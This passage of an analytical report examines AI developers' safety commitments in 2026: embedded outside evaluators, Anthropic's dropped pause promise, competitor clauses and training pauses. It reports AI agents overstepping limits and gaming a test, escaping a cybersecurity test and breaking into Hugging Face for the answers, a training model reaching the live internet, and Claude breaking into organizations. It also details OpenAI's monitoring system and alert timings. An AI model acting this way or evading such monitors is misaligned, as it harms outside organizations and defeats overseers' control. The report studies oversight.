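The cost of sharing secrets is the hardest to estimate. Evaluators may learn training methods that a rival could use, so a company has good reason to guard those methods. If sharing them made the company even a tenth of a percentage point more likely to lose the $500 billion position in the earlier example, the expected cost would be $500 million. Evaluators may also find problems that embarrass the company but that the public needs to hear about.

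### Testing schedules under pressure

According to METR, frontier developers' frameworks typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment. Competition puts the most pressure on tests just before deployment, because the company earns nothing from a finished model while it waits for results. We therefore expect developers to keep tests that run alongside development but cut back those that delay a release.

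The experience of outside testers partly supports this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testers who need more time at that stage are asking for it when a delay costs the company most. Apollo tests models for signs that they deceive their developers and hopes to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in arguing for earlier access.

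In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. Early checkpoints give testers more time by letting them start while training continues, but testers still have to repeat some of the work on the final model, which may behave differently.

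Anthropic's first framework called for full assessments every three months. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months, saying that frequent tests got in the way of better ones. This is plausible, since a team that is always preparing the next round has little time to improve its methods. But the change also halved the number of assessments Anthropic had to staff.

This case doesn't fit the narrower claim well. The assessments came due at fixed intervals, whether or not Anthropic was about to release a model, and the company still cut them back. A shortage of staff can lead a company to reduce testing even when the testing wouldn't delay a release.

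Anthropic has since changed its approach again. Under its current framework, it publishes Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk, and it aims to have outsiders review them. It also acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This lack of detail makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the company starts testing less, though it may honestly reflect how young the science is.

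OpenAI now does some of its testing during training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misbehavior throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It uses the results to help decide whether to continue or change the training. This testing causes no delay unless the company finds a problem, so it should last if the narrower claim is correct.

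There are also scientific reasons to test earlier. Apollo points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before release, with the danger depending partly on how well the company monitors the model. Models can also recognize a test and change their behavior. In an OpenAI study, models that often thought about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models.

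An evaluation run alongside development may not produce results in time. Anthropic completed its long laboratory trial on biological weapons, but by then the company had stronger models. A developer can keep its promise to run such a test and still make every important decision without the results.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that he wanted them to have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. He warned that safety measures such as monitoring have "significant costs", but thought they would be well worth the slower progress.

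GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators who work inside a company can see more than those who test a model from outside, and under stronger security controls, which is an advantage even for a company that worries about leaks. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for evaluators to raise serious concerns.

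More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published six days after Amodei's promise. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on what they find.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. These include time for a company to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but for other findings it mostly gives the company time to prepare its response.

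### OpenAI's first assessors

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
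| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | METR sets its own priorities within the access that OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

OpenAI promised these assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The resources include source code, model checkpoints, training data and conversations with staff, but each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees its task requires. Apollo, for example, will see selected unreleased models and records of behavior that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. Transluce will be able to read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

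Six people working for four months amounts to about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigators.

But this access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

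OpenAI also limits whom the assessors can talk to. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, which could reveal concerns that employees would not raise in an arranged interview. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

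Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Better tools for examining models may still make the models safer, but they don't give the public an independent check.

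### Disputes, publication and the power to delay

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee, which Transluce calls independent, is part of OpenAI's governance, so nobody outside the organization settles the dispute.

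Transluce controls the text of its report, within limits:

- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The committee gets the complete version, including anything Transluce has to leave out in public.

Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's warning may therefore never become public if the only evidence is from conversations and OpenAI declines to confirm it.

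Both assessors can tell readers when such limits affect their conclusions, and Transluce will list which requests for access OpenAI refused. This matters because OpenAI can still refuse a request, but not without the public finding out. Companies that quietly stopped reporting on their climate targets faced no such exposure.

Transluce's published terms give it no power to delay a release, and its strongest option is to take its concerns to the committee. The ban on publishing results about internal models weakens its influence further, because the public can't learn what it found in an unreleased model while there is still time to object. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little effect on companies' decisions.

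Giving assessors a veto would have drawbacks too. A mistaken veto could cost a company billions of dollars, so the company would want even more control over which assessors it admitted. A body that could delay a release would also need rules and an appeals process, which a six-week pilot lacks.

### Anthropic's progress

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. The company is also working with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and has held early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

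By this account, Anthropic acted about a month before OpenAI and offered broader access. But "employee-like" is Anthropic's own description, and METR's report should show how much its team could see.

Anthropic's choices also raise questions about independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture also helps companies deploy AI, so Accenture has reason to stay on good terms with developers. But its size makes it less dependent on a single client than a small laboratory would be. Anthropic believes the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

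METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected METR to use its own funding. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR will work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it will be able to compare the two companies' access from experience.

### What the companies have given up so far

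Embedding evaluators has cost OpenAI and Anthropic little money and, as far as their announcements show, has added no time before a release. Openness is the harder part of the promise, and it is where OpenAI has held back most. OpenAI has kept control over which employees evaluators can talk to, what further access they get, and what they can publish about internal models. So far, it has given up less than its program suggests. Anthropic appears to have accepted more openness, but less is public about its terms.

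OpenAI may have innocent reasons for its limits. Every additional person with access could leak a secret, and it makes sense to start with a small pilot. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI is mainly protecting its secrets, we would expect it to relax the rules as assessors prove trustworthy. If it mainly wants to avoid bad publicity, we would expect it to grant more technical access but keep its restrictions on employee conversations and on results about internal models.

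It is also unclear how voluntary the program is. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with acting when nobody was forcing it to. ITPro attributes the program to political pressure, and OpenAI links it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September agreement in which companies promised outside assessments. If pressure explains the program, OpenAI could narrow it further once attention fades. However, within a day researchers had pointed out the gap between Altman's promise and the actual terms, so the company could not narrow the program unnoticed.

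The promise will become expensive if an assessor finds a serious problem in a model the company is about to release. The company would then have to delay the release, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars a day, or go ahead and risk a public report that it did so despite the problem. Under Transluce's current terms, OpenAI would not face that report until after the release.

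## Anthropic's commitment to pause and rivals' competitor clauses

An outside evaluator's warning can delay a model only if the company has promised to pause or chooses to. Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped the promise in February 2026, having never had to pause under it.

### What Anthropic promised

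Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, before he joined Anthropic. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards quickly and to test rules that governments could later adopt. He says a long voluntary pause was never a central aim.

In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. It sorted those procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had to meet each level before its models reached the capabilities that required it.

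Later versions kept the promise for a time but loosened its terms. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on GovAI's history of the policy.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise, but allows weaker safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
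| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause and adds commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold at which two of those commitments apply |

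Anthropic made its exception for rivals much wider in October 2024. At first, it could relax its limits only in a case such as a reckless developer causing an imminent global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. After the change, it could relax them if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate it. As GovAI points out, this made the pause conditional in principle, although many people still thought it was binding.

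### A narrower security standard

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which include security for model weights and the filters against biological misuse. On 14 May it also narrowed the security standard. The standard already excluded threats from highly sophisticated state-controlled insiders, and the change extended that exclusion to all state-controlled insiders and any other sophisticated insiders.

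Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one. Karnofsky reports that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had always assumed it was less demanding.

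Both the reasoning and the confusion may be genuine. Still, Anthropic changed the requirement the first time the promise could have forced a delay over security. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that the company altered its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient.

### Protecting the weights from states

Anthropic's main new security measure under ASL-3 was a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are enormous files, so the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. If the weights took up two terabytes and a thief could copy only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 200 days.

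Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, and that the push for ASL-3 led Anthropic to expand its security team faster. But he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

The old policy's next levels would have required far stronger safeguards. Staff generally understood it to require protection from state-backed hackers once models could substantially help a state's weapons program or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach such abilities within two years.

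The research organization RAND ranks security on a scale from 1 to 5. GovAI describes level 4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Level 5 is meant to stop the best-resourced states. RAND considers it currently impossible and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve state-proof security in time without either pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for instance by offering models only in very limited settings.

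He doesn't put a price on this, but the six-week delay in the earlier example directly cost $1.6 billion, and at that rate a one-year pause would cost roughly $14 billion. Anthropic could also fall out of the leading group after a year without new models. If the pause raised the chance of losing its $500 billion position by 50 percentage points, the expected loss would be another $250 billion.

Better security would also protect that position from thieves. But the pause would pay for itself only if it made a theft that destroyed the company's position about 53 percentage points less likely. Developers therefore have only a limited commercial reason to keep promises about weight security. Stopping criminals and rivals may be worth the cost to the company, but most of the benefit of stopping a hostile state goes to everyone else.

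Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved level 4 security into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It also promises to carry out ambitious research projects on stronger security if its models reach the threshold for automating AI research.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with three that depend on its competitors. They appear in Appendix A of version 3.0 and remain in version 3.4.

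| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it does |
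| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

GovAI explains that this reverses the old arrangement. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

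The rule for a company in the lead resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may benefit from waiting until either its rival or safety research catches up. But a clear lead is rare in this market, where a company typically holds first place for about seven weeks.

The rule for careful competitors is also hard to satisfy, because every competitor has to meet the standard. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all five did would be only about a third. In the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

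Both duties to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain.

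In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI counts as doubling the speed of progress only if progress speeds up in absolute terms. Suppose human researchers alone would manage only a threefold gain in a year, and AI keeps the gain at ninefold. AI then lets the company do two years of human work in one, but this would not count as doubling the speed. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

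Under this definition, Appendix A would not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, unless the model also met the test for AI research. Anthropic does promise filters for such a model. Since April it has also said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, though it could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking that promise.

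### Who decides whether the conditions hold

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the company's independent trust must also approve the decision.

Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a report on a highly capable model leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. This gives people outside management some influence, but the company still judges whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals are careful.

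The standard of evidence makes this discretion more important. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its rivals' caution. It acknowledges that it often won't have enough information, so it may proceed when in doubt. Under version 2.0, it had to make the case that a model was far from a dangerous threshold, so doubt was a reason to add protection.

Karnofsky sees these commitments as a way to signal intentions and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He opposed stricter wording because Anthropic can't see its rivals' unreleased models or all of their safeguards. A duty to pause whenever it lacked evidence about them could force it into a costly pause that nobody thought sensible.

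METR could fill part of that gap from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but it may not be free to tell either company what it learns about the other.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Karnofsky says a lone pause would have drawbacks besides letting the least careful developers set the pace. Some companies close behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to hire and raise money. Anthropic would look alarmist, because nobody can yet prove that current models are dangerous enough to justify stopping. He also thinks a company that proposes a general slowdown has more influence if it is at the frontier.

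These arguments justify an exception for when rivals are careless, but the old policy already had one. They don't justify letting Anthropic cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else, which is what Mowshowitz objects to in the new version.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the exception, but decided against it. This was partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and partly because using the exception at the last minute would have shown other developers that promises last only until they become inconvenient. GovAI also prefers changing the policy openly. It fears that Anthropic would have been tempted to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

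GovAI also concludes from Anthropic's argument that if only common rules can solve the problem, the company should campaign hard for them, and that its efforts in early 2026 fell short. By the end of November, nine months after the company dropped its promise, Amodei was calling for mandatory tests by government agencies or outside organizations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That answers part of GovAI's criticism.

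### Pressure on the company's own judgment

If reaching a threshold would require a company to pause, the company has a reason to deny reaching it. Karnofsky says this created strong pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models fell short of the next thresholds, though he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable judgments. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous without having to pause, so its staff should find it easier to be candid.

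This is a good argument against letting a company assess itself when so much depends on the answer, but a weaker one against the pause, since an independent assessor could have applied the old thresholds without the same pressure. The new policy leaves some of that pressure in place, because Anthropic can now avoid a delay by finding that it has no clear lead, that a rival is careless, or that its models are not yet highly capable.

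Anthropic revised its definition of a highly capable model in April and again in July. It says the threshold has been hard to define. That is plausible, but a company under commercial pressure might have made the same changes.

Chris Painter of METR worries that without fixed triggers, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Karnofsky answers that the old triggers did not provide such a moment either, as the ambiguous biology tests showed.

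### Goals the company can reach

Karnofsky argues that people work harder toward a demanding but achievable goal than toward an impossible one. The filters against biological misuse were difficult but feasible. Security that could withstand state attackers seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive.

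Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it says are not hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching all the participants in its public bounty program combined at finding weaknesses in its filters. It gave itself until January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system.

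Anthropic finished a difficult research task almost three months early, which supports Karnofsky's argument. But Anthropic also chose the goal, the deadline and the test. GovAI likens this to a company grading its own homework. It suggests some inexpensive ways to make the promises firmer, such as a minimum number of staff working on the goals or a board vote before the company deploys models above a certain capability level.

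Missing a goal also has milder consequences than it used to. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep people working toward the goals, though he admits he can't be sure. The October version of the roadmap will test this on a subject closer to the old promise. It includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

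### Risk reduction per unit of pain

Karnofsky's standard is risk reduction per unit of "business pain." Suppose that Anthropic's filters cost $300 million a year and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while a one-year pause costs $14 billion and lowers it by one percentage point. The filters would then reduce risk nearly five times as much per dollar.

A company can use the calculation to decide which measure to take first, but not to decide when it has done enough. In the example, the pause removes ten times as much risk as the filters. If the danger left after all the inexpensive measures were unacceptable, a low return per dollar on further measures would be a poor reason to accept that danger.

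Much of the disagreement depends on how people understand the danger. Karnofsky thinks modest improvements each make a catastrophe somewhat less likely, and he doesn't believe disaster is nearly certain without dramatically better protection. Someone who does believe that will see little value in steady improvements that never slow a company down. The ratio also compares the company's pain with a risk that falls mostly on other people, who may reasonably want the company to accept more pain than it would choose.

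### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for dropping the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it later, but he still considers it broken because people had relied on it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

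Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he argues that the company benefited from the promise and should be held to account for breaking it. Like the companies that announced climate targets, Anthropic received part of the benefit before it had to keep its promise, because recruits and critics trusted it more.

Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks he and his colleagues showed poor judgment by presenting the commitments as more binding than they were.

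The timing is harder to defend, because outsiders spent a year relying on a promise that a senior adviser, Karnofsky, was working to remove. Thomas recalls that staff had wide access to early discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the following month. Anthropic then published two more versions that still contained the promise, and announced the change only in February 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before publication, so the early discussions did not amount to a decision.

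Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is dishonorable. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was what enforced the promise. In the earlier inequality, that anger is part of P, the penalty for breaking a commitment. If critics forgave every well-argued revision, P would be close to zero, and the promise would show only what the company currently wanted to do.

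Customers do not seem to have penalized Anthropic much for dropping its commitment to pause. Its revenue grew by almost 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, just after the change. Any damage to its hiring or its credibility with governments would be harder to see.

### What rivals' frameworks allow

Other developers had also made their commitments depend on what their rivals did. The table compares four frameworks as they stood in late 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. Stelling and colleagues analyzed all four, and the terms for OpenAI come from its April 2025 framework.

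| Company | How rivals affect its duties | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than that developer |
| Google DeepMind | It may justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds to that from competitors' models | It names no method for weighing the risk |
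| Meta | A threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario | None needed, because the threshold simply does not apply otherwise |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones | It must acknowledge the overall danger and press for regulation |

Meta's competitor clause weakens what otherwise looks like the industry's plainest promise to stop developing a critically dangerous model. If another company's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not reach the threshold, and Meta would have nothing to announce.

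GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind had already moved in that direction by adding its competitor clause in the third version of its framework. Stelling and colleagues list this among changes that companies made without clear justification. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its rewrite at length.

Such clauses can lower standards across the industry even if every company obeys its own. Suppose each developer allows itself to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After seven such releases, the riskiest model is almost twice as risky as the original. OpenAI's clause offers better protection against this, because OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival but must keep them more protective than the rival's.

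The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. The case for flexible thresholds is strongest for misuse, because a developer prevents little harm by withholding an ability that criminals can already get elsewhere.

The same reasoning fails if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model. Two developers that each run an independent 10% risk of such a disaster create a combined risk of 19%. The second adds nine percentage points, almost as much as the first, so its rival's risk doesn't justify its own. A better competitor clause would therefore apply to misuse but not to loss of control.

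The clauses also give one careless company a great deal of influence. If that company built a highly capable model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements, Google DeepMind could describe the risk added by its own models as small, and Anthropic would have no duty to match the more careful developers.

Companies can still do more than their policies require. Anthropic is using the six-week training delay it announced in November 2026 partly to set up computing systems that protect weights better. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the delay a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but it is far shorter than the pause Karnofsky feared Anthropic's old commitment would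 require, which might have lasted years.

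## The training pauses and withheld models of 2026

Anthropic's six-week training delay was the latest of several pauses in 2026. Between February and November, Anthropic and OpenAI each interrupted some of their training and held back at least one model, although no law required it. This suggests that competition does not always force developers to give up costly restraint.

| Company | What it stopped | When | For how long |
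|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | From February | Four months |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Unconfirmed |
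| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra out by early December |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | From November | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

### OpenAI from July to September

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face to try to get the test's answers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. In response, OpenAI shut off frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It later restored some of this work in a more restricted form, after checking each case.

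On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. It cited this as one reason for caution in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

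OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so the company was partly keeping a written promise. It slowed down before it was certain that Astra had reached that level.

On the same day, however, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the document dates from December 2023 and that the company said it no longer suited the systems it was building. A day earlier, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) had covered reports that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Other teams may have taken over that work, but OpenAI was weakening or replacing parts of its safety system in the same week that it made sacrifices to follow it.

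The September pause also followed an incident, in which a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it then "paused training and evaluation of our most capable models", and that this came "at a real competitive cost". The essay doesn't give the length of the pause or the size of the cost.

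On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. The model was finished or nearly finished, so OpenAI had already paid for most of its development.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so shelving it left the company without a new model for two months at most. By early December, Mowshowitz was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model (*AI #197*). OpenAI reports testing GPT-6.2 for the kind of behavior that worried its researchers in September, including whether agents exceed their permissions or attack systems outside their task.

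### What it costs to watch the agents

Apart from the pauses, OpenAI took on a running cost. It now has a system that monitors models while they train and work inside the company:

- Classifiers look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity at every token.
- If they find one, other models review its reasoning and its use of tools.
- AI agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

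OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity.

Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. That was an easy test, because OpenAI built the system with that attack in mind. The September escape is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

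OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though this varies with the type of work. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and it includes the many attempts a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning. Because the 20% applies only to monitored inference, the increase in OpenAI's total computing is smaller. If monitored inference used 30% of the total, monitoring would add 6%.

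This is still far more than the roughly 0.8% that Anthropic's newest filters against biological misuse add to the cost of running a model. Yet OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. In August, the monitoring covered training and tests that involved tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of Astra's work with tools. It now covers every frontier reinforcement learning run and evaluation, and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

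A developer that dropped every expensive safeguard would not have done this, but OpenAI also has a strong interest in preventing another break-in. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted. Monitoring has a high direct cost D in the earlier inequality, but OpenAI also learned from the July incident how large the penalty P for going without it could be.

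The monitoring figure leaves out the cost of moving research to more secure computers. OpenAI reports that the move took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. A significant number of workloads were still on hold in mid-August, and the company was moving safety and alignment research first. Capability research that remained on hold was delayed even after the official pause ended.

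### Anthropic's earlier delays

Anthropic held back a model before OpenAI did. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei defended the company's record in October 2026 by saying it had kept Mythos from the public for four months. Amodei was counting from February, two months before Anthropic announced the model and gave its partners access. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

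Withholding the model may have sacrificed more competitive advantage than any other restraint of the year. By Amodei's own estimate, Anthropic had the best model and rivals needed several months to catch up, so each week of waiting used up part of a lead that developers rarely have. Giving partners access reduced the loss.

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic saw no need for one, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practice) for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, since a company can pause its riskiest environments and continue the rest of its training.

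In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations.

### The November essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out his ideas for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had put off pretraining a model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

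He presented the delay as proactive and said Anthropic would extend it if the work had not gone well enough by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives details of the work:

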